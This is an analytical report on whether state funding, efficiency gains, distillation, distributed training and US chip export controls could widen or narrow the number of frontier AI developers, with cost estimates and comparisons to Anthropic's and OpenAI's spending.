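MGX's founding partners are the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In 2026 it co-led funding rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI, and it bought more Anthropic shares in the November offering. By then its Anthropic stake had gained about $20 billion in value.

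The UAE's MGX closed a $49 billion fund in the summer. That equals 12% of the $416.6 billion that AI companies had raised in 2026 by then, a total given in Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Pension funds and other institutions supplied part of the $49 billion, so it isn't all state money. MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. That would pay for half of Anthropic's research compute, but MGX spreads its money over competing developers, data centres and drug discovery.

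These investments haven't obviously changed the number of developers. OpenAI and Anthropic attract plenty of other investors, and MGX doesn't control either company. xAI may have needed the money more, since its place at the frontier is less secure.

MGX's plans in France are more likely to add a developer. MGX intends to build up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity there with Mistral and the French state investment bank Bpifrance, and Mistral will get priority access. By comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But at $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $25 billion a year. The $2 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025 would cover less than a month of that, so other tenants would have to use most of the campus unless its backers paid Mistral's rent.

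Abu Dhabi has also funded its own developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, which released Falcon 180B in 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Since then, Abu Dhabi's largest projects have mainly served American developers. In 2025, for example, G42 announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI.

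G42 may end up under foreign control. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, partly to secure advanced chips after 2027.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia owns its AI company, Humain, outright. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, holds 51%, and the state oil company Aramco recently acquired the other 49%. Aramco will contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than four weeks.

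Humain can also borrow up to $667 million from the state's National Infrastructure Fund, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides the sum into $293 million for chips drawing about 25 megawatts and $373 million for grid connections that could eventually supply a gigawatt. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, 25 megawatts would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents, almost enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in four months. That hardware would cost about $750 million at Epoch AI's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, so the chip loan probably covers only part of it.

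Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. At $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $114 billion, about 35 times the Aramco cash and the two loans combined. PIF manages roughly $900 billion, but it has told its companies to draw less on state money. Humain is therefore seeking outside investors and hopes to list its shares by 2029.

Humain develops Arabic-language models, but much of its new capacity is for others. An unnamed American customer is due to receive 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October agreement with Nvidia, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain could become a frontier developer if it kept its chips for its own research, but it would lose the rent that helps pay for them.

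### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is inviting companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres meant to support frontier training. The headline budget is €30 billion ($34 billion), less than Anthropic's compute bill for one year. Governments would provide about €10 billion and private investors the rest (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

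Little of this money is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The combined €2 billion would pay for three weeks of Anthropic's compute. Most of the remaining public money depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028 and has not yet been agreed by member states.

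Public money for the EU's AI gigafactories will buy computing time, while industrial consortia will own and run the sites. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the EU and member states as an "anchor customer" whose orders make it less risky for companies to build the sites.

The plan calls for three sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each and four with at least 75,000, or 600,000 in total. Suppose each chip is worth two H100s, although those on sale in 2028 will probably be better:

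- All seven sites would have 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Anthropic used at the end of 2025.
- If governments received a third of the capacity, matching their share of the funding, they would have 400,000, about two-thirds of what xAI used then.

If governments gave their whole share to one developer, Europe might have a company near the 2025 frontier. Instead, they plan to divide it among researchers, public bodies and companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms. That would help many organisations train older or more specialised models, but would not add a frontier developer.

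### A joint European laboratory

On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Unlike the gigafactories, EFAI will do its own research, so it comes closer to being a new publicly backed developer.

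EFAI's budget is tiny by frontier standards. It has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Most of that is private money, since Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports €800 million of private commitments over five years, with governments contributing computing time. If the full €1 billion also covers five years, it comes to about $230 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in two days.

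The computing time is more useful than the budget suggests. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running constantly. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million hours on H100s. EFAI could therefore complete one such run a year, using more compute than most Claude models did, but it would have only 31 million hours left for experiments. Anthropic, by contrast, uses most of its research compute for work other than the final runs.

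EFAI plans to study new types of AI, such as models of the physical world, rather than copy the leaders. If one of these worked much better than current methods, a small laboratory could matter a great deal, but its budget alone can't make that happen.

A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to aim far higher and has proposed that it hold 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. Six American companies alone now invest at a rate of $1 trillion a year. Even if world spending stayed at that level, buying 15% of the new capacity would cost about $150 billion a year, more than four times the gigafactories' entire budget. Europe could also reach the target by hosting American companies' data centres, which would not add any developers.

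### China's many public investors

China probably spends more public money on AI than any other country, but spreads it widely. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the government would invest up to 400 billion yuan, about $56 billion, in AI that year. This is more than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. If a similar sum went to one developer every year, China could match the spending of the leading American laboratories.

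The Chinese government spreads its support across chip factories, data centres, power supply and hundreds of companies. The third phase of its national chip fund has 344 billion yuan of capital, and a national AI fund created in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The AI fund's entire capital could pay for 11 weeks of Anthropic's compute.

Chinese cities invest directly in developers. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into Z.ai, enough to cover nearly five months of the company's expenses at the rate it spent in the first half of that year. Local government money can keep a developer of this size in business, but it doesn't pay for frontier research.

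Local governments also make computing cheaper. Shanghai offers computing vouchers, and some provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. Electricity accounts for about 7% of the yearly cost of an American data centre, so halving the bill would save 3% or 4% of that cost. The saving is probably larger in China because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

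Public ownership doesn't always bring a developer much money, or give the state much financial control. A state-backed fund has held 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, with the right to appoint a director, but ByteDance pays for its research from its own business. Chinese support has helped keep several developers going without making any of them a state laboratory. If Beijing merged them, as Romeo Dean's forecast assumed, the country might gain one frontier developer but lose several smaller ones.

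### Smaller national programmes

South Korea, Japan, Britain and India each fund domestic AI with enough money to support a serious research group, but not a competitor to OpenAI.

South Korea's National Growth Fund planned to put about 30 trillion won, roughly $20 billion, into AI over five years. In August 2025, the government chose five teams to develop national models with subsidised chips, and planned to eliminate teams until two remained. This approach concentrates the money better than Europe's programme does, but the companies still have to pay for most of their research.

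Japan has considered funding something closer to a new national developer. Newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government would give about 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) over five years to a company formed by SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others. The company would build a large domestic model, partly for use in robots. Britain allocated £2 billion to its AI plan in 2025, including money for public computing and for investment in British companies. India's $1.25 billion programme mainly gives researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips.

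The table compares these programmes with Anthropic's $39 billion. It spreads the gigafactories' public money over eight years, Britain's over four and the other multi-year sums over five.

| Programme | Average per year | Share of Anthropic's compute bill | Who decides what to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Up to $10 billion | 25% | The companies it invests in |
| South Korea, AI part of the growth fund | $4 billion | 10% | Korean companies |
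| Humain, Aramco cash and state loans | $3.3 billion (2026) | 8% | Humain and its tenants |
| China's national AI fund | $1.7 billion | 4% | The companies it invests in |
| EU gigafactories, public share | $1.4 billion | 4% | Users of the computing time |
| Japan's planned developer | $1.3 billion | 3% | The new company |
| Britain's AI plan | $0.7 billion | 2% | Researchers and companies |
| EFAI | $0.2 billion | 0.6% | The laboratory |
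| India's AI programme | $0.25 billion | 0.6% | Researchers and start-ups |

### The United States

The US government has more to gain from existing developers than from creating another, since the five largest are all American. It has mostly been their customer and host.

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, the four contracts would pay for about a week of Anthropic's compute. Contracts of this size help a developer sell to other agencies, but they don't determine whether it can afford research.

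Public computing programmes serve scientists. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource for academics, and a pilot began the following year. The Energy Department later announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice would match one large European gigafactory and could train a model using 10^26 FLOP in a few weeks. To support a frontier programme, however, the laboratory would have to divert much of the system from science for months.

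US federal equity and loans have gone to suppliers. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and lent $1 billion to help restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make data centre loans cheaper. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout.

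Such a guarantee could change the number of developers because it would help borrowers the way Broadcom's promise helped Anthropic. If the US government offered it to any qualified company, a newcomer without a rich supplier might be able to borrow for its first large data centre, but if only OpenAI or Anthropic qualified, it would widen their lead.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. If the government ran this as a single project and merged the five large developers into one organisation, there would be four fewer developers. It could instead pay several companies to compete, which would cost more but keep the number higher.

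### Could a state outspend the companies?

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American economic output in their most expensive year. The same effort today would provide roughly:

- $120 billion a year in the United States
- $80 billion a year in China, and about the same in the European Union as a whole
- $20 billion a year in Germany
- $15 billion to $17 billion a year in Japan, Britain or India

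The United States, China and a united Europe could therefore pay Anthropic's current compute bill two or three times over. Germany could pay for Anthropic's research compute, but not its staff as well. If staying at the frontier costs $100 billion a year by 2030, only the United States could afford it with an effort on this scale. China and the EU would need to spend about 0.5% of their output, which is far less than most large countries spend on defence.

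Gulf states have smaller economies but large savings. Saudi Arabia's PIF has $900 billion, which would cover nine years of research at $100 billion a year if the fund could sell all its assets at their current value. But much of the money is invested in Saudi companies and construction projects, and selling them would mean giving up the kingdom's plans for other industries.

States can also fund a money-losing laboratory for ten years, while OpenAI has to persuade investors again every few months. This advantage matters most after a crash, when private money is scarce and chips are cheap.

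### Chips, staff and speed

Money doesn't guarantee a government access to chips. Europe's gigafactories will depend on American-designed chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Governments would also be competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have contracts for years of supply. For the Gulf states and China, access also depends on American export policy.

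High electricity prices are a weaker objection. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. Prices that high would raise the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site from $8.5 billion to between $9.1 billion and $9.7 billion, an increase of at most 14%. A long wait for a grid connection would be a bigger problem, which may be why Saudi Arabia is paying for the grid before most of the chips.

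Experienced researchers are harder to hire than computers are to buy, and their pay is a large part of the cost of developing a model. Anthropic can offer them stock in a company worth more than $1 trillion, while a non-profit such as EFAI has no shares to give. A government could offer higher salaries instead, but voters may object if a public laboratory pays a researcher many times more than a minister.

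Europe's programme also shows how slowly several governments act together. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states signed the joint purchasing agreement. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets a deadline of 4 February 2027 for one of the two groups of bids, because some countries needed more time to approve their budgets. The sites should open within 18 months of selection, so even without further delay they will probably start operating in the second half of 2028.

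That may be too late. An EU envoy said in November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). By that estimate, time will run out by the end of May 2028, before the first gigafactory opens. The Centre for Future Generations described an earlier plan for a European "Frontier AI initiative", which was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, it will start about a year late.

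Gulf states and China's central government are more likely than Europe to create a new frontier developer by 2030, if they can get the chips, because they could decide almost as quickly as a single owner. xAI caught up with the leaders within a year and a half of its founding because one person could decide to buy the chips and hire the staff.

### A state developer could push out a private one

Even a successful state laboratory might not raise the total number of developers. Suppose the market has room for three developers, as in the entry model's main example, and a government funds a fourth and covers its losses. The three private developers then no longer earn enough to pay for their research. Eventually one of them leaves and the other two can cover their costs again, which leaves three developers, one of them public.

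The number of developers that can afford frontier training rises only if the new laboratory takes few customers from the others. It might serve mainly its own government, or a home market that foreign developers can't enter, as in China. EFAI would hardly affect other developers' sales if it published its research instead of selling models, but governments and donors would then have to cover all its costs every year.

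## Could efficiency gains keep the field wider?

A developer without a rich parent company or a government behind it could still stay near the frontier if training became cheap enough. Better methods make it cheaper to reach any existing capability, but the leading developers use them too. In late 2026, the best downloadable models are three to six months behind the best closed ones, and some developers of those downloadable models spend far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. They keep up partly by copying methods and learning from models that others paid to develop, which makes it much cheaper to follow the frontier than to lead it.

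### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developers with the most money can move further ahead.

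Part of the saving comes from cheaper chips and part from algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If everyone can use those methods, a capability that first required a $1 billion training run becomes cheaper quickly:

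- after one year: $1 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $170 million
- after two years: $1 billion ÷ 36 ≈ $28 million
- after three years: $1 billion ÷ 216 ≈ $4.6 million

Many more developers can afford $28 million than $1 billion. But the original developer can spend $1 billion again two years later and get a model that would have cost $36 billion with the old methods. If it also raises its spending 2.4-fold a year, in line with the past cost trend, its new model would have cost about $207 billion with those methods. A newcomer that spends $28 million will match the original $1 billion model but be further behind the frontier than before.

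Smaller developers can catch up if extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A leader gains little from improving it further. General-purpose AI doesn't seem close to such a ceiling, because Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks. And in fields such as trading and law, where one side's gain is the other's loss, customers may pay a lot for even a slightly better model.

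### How reliable is the sixfold estimate?

Ho and colleagues combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share training methods, to see how much extra compute improves a model. They attributed to better methods any progress at the frontier that extra compute could not explain.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three model families, all generations of Meta's Llama. Across the three, the estimated yearly saving ranges from none to 50-fold. At 50-fold, the $1 billion capability would cost $20 million after one year.

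Other estimates vary almost as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several of about three- to fourfold a year, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives 16- to 60-fold. MIRI looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, whereas Ho and colleagues looked at frontier models and left out those trained on another model's outputs. Both could be roughly right, since it is easier to reproduce a known capability with little compute than to reach a new one.

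### What if the methods stay secret?

If a developer keeps its methods secret for a year, it can then spend $170 million to reproduce a capability that first cost it $1 billion, while a newcomer still has to pay close to $1 billion. Cheaper chips would lower costs for both.

A rough calculation shows how far behind this leaves the newcomer. On the older trend, the leaders' training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. If their methods also become six times as efficient, their effective compute, meaning what they would need with unchanged methods, grows 27-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods is therefore where the leader was log 10 ÷ log 27 = 0.7 years ago. If its methods are a year old, it also needs six times as much compute for the same result:

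| Compute compared with the leader | Lag if methods spread immediately | Lag if methods spread after a year |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 4 months | 11 months |
| One tenth | 8 months | 15 months |
| One hundredth | 17 months | 23 months |

Frontier developers now normally keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when employees change jobs, when information leaks and when other researchers make the same discovery. SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that developers of open models also reverse-engineer the leaders' advances, so the gap between them widens after each breakthrough and then narrows.

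### What have cheaper models cost?

The most famous low figure is DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3, which it released in December 2024. DeepSeek multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that the result excluded earlier research and experiments. Other published costs are even narrower:

- DeepSeek spent $294,000 on turning V3 into the reasoning model R1, which doesn't include the cost of V3.
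- MiniMax spent about $535,000 on the reinforcement learning of its M1 model. That is 0.4% of the roughly $141 million it spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025.
- News reports put the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. Moonshot replied that this was not an official figure, and that the cost was hard to state because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

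None of these figures is the cost of developing a model from scratch. They do show that the final run can be very cheap, and independent estimates of training compute agree. The table takes compute and capability scores from Epoch AI and prices each run at $2 to $3 per H100-hour:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | $690 million to $1 billion | 147 |
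| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | $90 million to $140 million | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | $6 million to $9 million | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million to $12 million | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using an estimated one-eleventh or so of the compute. The scores are too uncertain to show which model was better. The small size of most of Anthropic's 2026 runs also suggests that a single run is no longer the main obstacle for a smaller developer.

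Newer models are larger, but their final training runs probably still cost tens of millions of dollars. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. If Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 10^25 FLOP and would cost $14 million to $41 million at 2026 prices. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses about 3% of them per token, as K2 did, training it on the same amount of data would cost $22 million to $66 million.

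The best guide to the cost of training Mistral Large 4 is its predecessor, Large 3, which Mistral trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Three months on that cluster would cost $13 million to $39 million at H100 prices. Large 4 is bigger and probably cost more. These guesses cover only the final training run and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### How far behind are they?

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Most of the less well-funded challengers release open-weight models, so researchers often use the gap between open-weight and closed models to judge how well developers with small budgets keep up. The gap is an imperfect measure because rich companies such as Amazon and Meta have also released open-weight models.

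Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a combined index:

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 95 days |
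| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 days |

The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Amazon can spend far more than Moonshot, so money alone doesn't determine who stays close.

Other measurements from 2026 are similar. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. At the pace Mozilla measured, that lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can. Some customers will accept this gap for a lower price, but those who want an AI system to work alone for a whole day may not.

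The true gap is probably wider, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Barry also found a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general capability (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*).

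A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods should lag by about eight to ten months. It would normally need a third of the leader's compute to cut that lag to three or four months. Challengers that achieve the shorter lag with less compute must be getting help from another source, unless the tests overstate their models' capabilities.

### Learning from a stronger model

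Distillation helps somewhat. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, removes the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's parameters or training data.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well training a model on another model's output can work. It used R1 to produce most of about 800,000 examples and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them. That model solved 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. The same starting model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

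The examples are also cheap. If the stronger model cost $20 per million tokens, 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $160,000. The stronger model's developer may have spent billions of dollars on the research that made those answers possible.

But a developer that depends on distillation will usually stay behind the leaders, because distillation works best when a better model already exists. Distillation also reduces what the leaders can earn from their research, and if they cut that research in response, followers would have less to copy. Governments and leading developers are trying to restrict distillation, which could leave followers further behind even if efficiency keeps improving.

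### Training across many sites

Smaller organisations might also pool their chips. This is difficult because chips normally exchange corrections after every training step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2023, Google DeepMind showed on small models that eight groups of chips could communicate 500 times less often this way without making the result worse.

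Training runs over the ordinary internet are still small. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training of a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest such run documented by early 2026 was Covenant-72B, in which independent participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. It took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and a 200th of 10^26 FLOP.

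Large companies have done much bigger training runs by connecting their own data centres with fast private links. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several sites in 2023, using an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 across several sites.

Distributed training makes it easier to find enough power and space, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs. It would help a group that already has chips in several places. Europe's seven planned gigafactories could train one model together, for example, if their owners and governments agreed to give up the computing time. A start-up without chips would still have to pay for them.

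### Finding better methods takes compute

Low training costs can also be misleading when they leave out the cost of discovering the methods that make them possible. If a developer tests 1,000 ideas, each with 1% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, the tests together use ten times as much compute as the run and cost $1.4 billion to $4.1 billion. If ten of the ideas work, a competitor that learns which ones can repeat those tests for $14 million to $41 million.

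This gives the developers with the most research compute the best chance of finding new methods first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that developers with much less compute than Anthropic, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, find it harder to run experiments. Talented researchers can make up some of the difference by choosing better experiments, but they still have to run them.

Small experiments may also fail to reveal the most valuable ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In one hypothetical example, a new model design saves 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A developer that could afford only the smaller test might reject the design.

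Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Together, these gains multiplied efficiency by about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year, well below most estimates for larger models. Patel and Han think the new designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible. If so, the developers with the most chips gained the most from those designs.

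However, Patel and Han tested only public methods, at a scale 400,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2's. We can infer little from their results about a developer such as Moonshot, whose runs are already large enough to benefit from most of these designs. The results are more discouraging for a university or a start-up with a few hundred chips.

### Will automated research widen the gap?

AI systems that do AI research could strengthen the leaders' advantage, as Korinek and Vipra warned. A developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many of these systems and give them ten times as much compute for experiments.

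Davidson's *Updates from METR report* estimates that AI had already made research about twice as fast by November 2026, and that a shortage of compute for experiments had not held it back. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later. Chips matter in both cases, either to run the AI researchers or to test their ideas.

OpenAI's training record may show a similar acceleration. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Cotra and Denain work at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

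If AI systems doing research caused this change, OpenAI could soon be far ahead of developers with less compute. But human research could also explain it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI failed to make its pretraining runs larger for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, which would produce the same sharp break.

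Other data also make a general acceleration less certain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 too, but with a less obvious break, and that two broad capability indices show no break at that time. Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which explains much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

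So far the challengers haven't fallen further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag than Kimi K3, even though OpenAI's loss fell quickly throughout that period. But Raschka compares only public models, and OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, its best public one. A growing internal lead would not show up in the lag until the laboratories released those models.

Suppose automated research doubles the pace of a leader's progress, so that its methods become 36 times as efficient each year instead of six, and none of the extra gains reach other developers. A follower that starts with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's compute would have a sixtieth of the leader's effective compute after one year, and less than a 300th after two. Its lag would grow more slowly, from 8 months to 10 and then 14, because the leader would make more progress each month.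 A follower could therefore seem fairly close in time while its model became much less competitive.

The follower could reduce this gap by renting the leader's public models or using open-weight ones for its own research. It would still have fewer chips to run them on, and it would depend on competitors to keep selling access to models that could help it catch up.

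## Could regulation widen or narrow the field?

American chip controls are the rules now in force that are most likely to change the number of frontier developers, because they make it harder for a Chinese company to join the five leaders. Safety rules cost too little to push out a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year, though they can hurt smaller ones. Proposals to slow the leaders could let others catch up, depending on how governments write them.

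### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. The US Commerce Department had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover cloud computing services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November closed most of this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Computing becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions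 of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about seven months to complete a run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A developer might still rent that many chips at each of several sites, which would help with experiments and serving users. But the limit applies to the combined total if the sites are networked to work as one.

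Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so most of the effects are still to come. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Moonshot model started two months behind the best closed models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and fell further behind until the next release, a one-year gap would raise the company's average lag from five months to eight. With fewer chips, each model would probably also start further behind.

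The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts for a year, at $8.5 billion per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China itself, equal to about four-fifths of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Chinese developers may therefore train at home and use foreign data centres mainly to serve customers.

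### Could China still produce a frontier developer?

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much more computing the United States will have than Chinese firms in 2030. To turn these ratios into something closer to a count of developers, suppose that the largest American developer uses a fifth of all the computing in the United States:

| US controls | Chinese chip production | US computing compared with China's, 2030 | All Chinese firms' computing compared with the largest American developer's |
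|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Strong | 3 times | 167% |
| Loose | Weak | 5 times | 100% |
| Strict | Strong | 5 times | 100% |
| Strict | Weak | 17 times | 29% |

In the first case, China could support one or two frontier developers, but only if they got most of the country's computing. In the last case, even a single national project with every chip available to Chinese firms would be smaller relative to the leader than xAI was at the end of 2025, when xAI was 36% of the leader's size.

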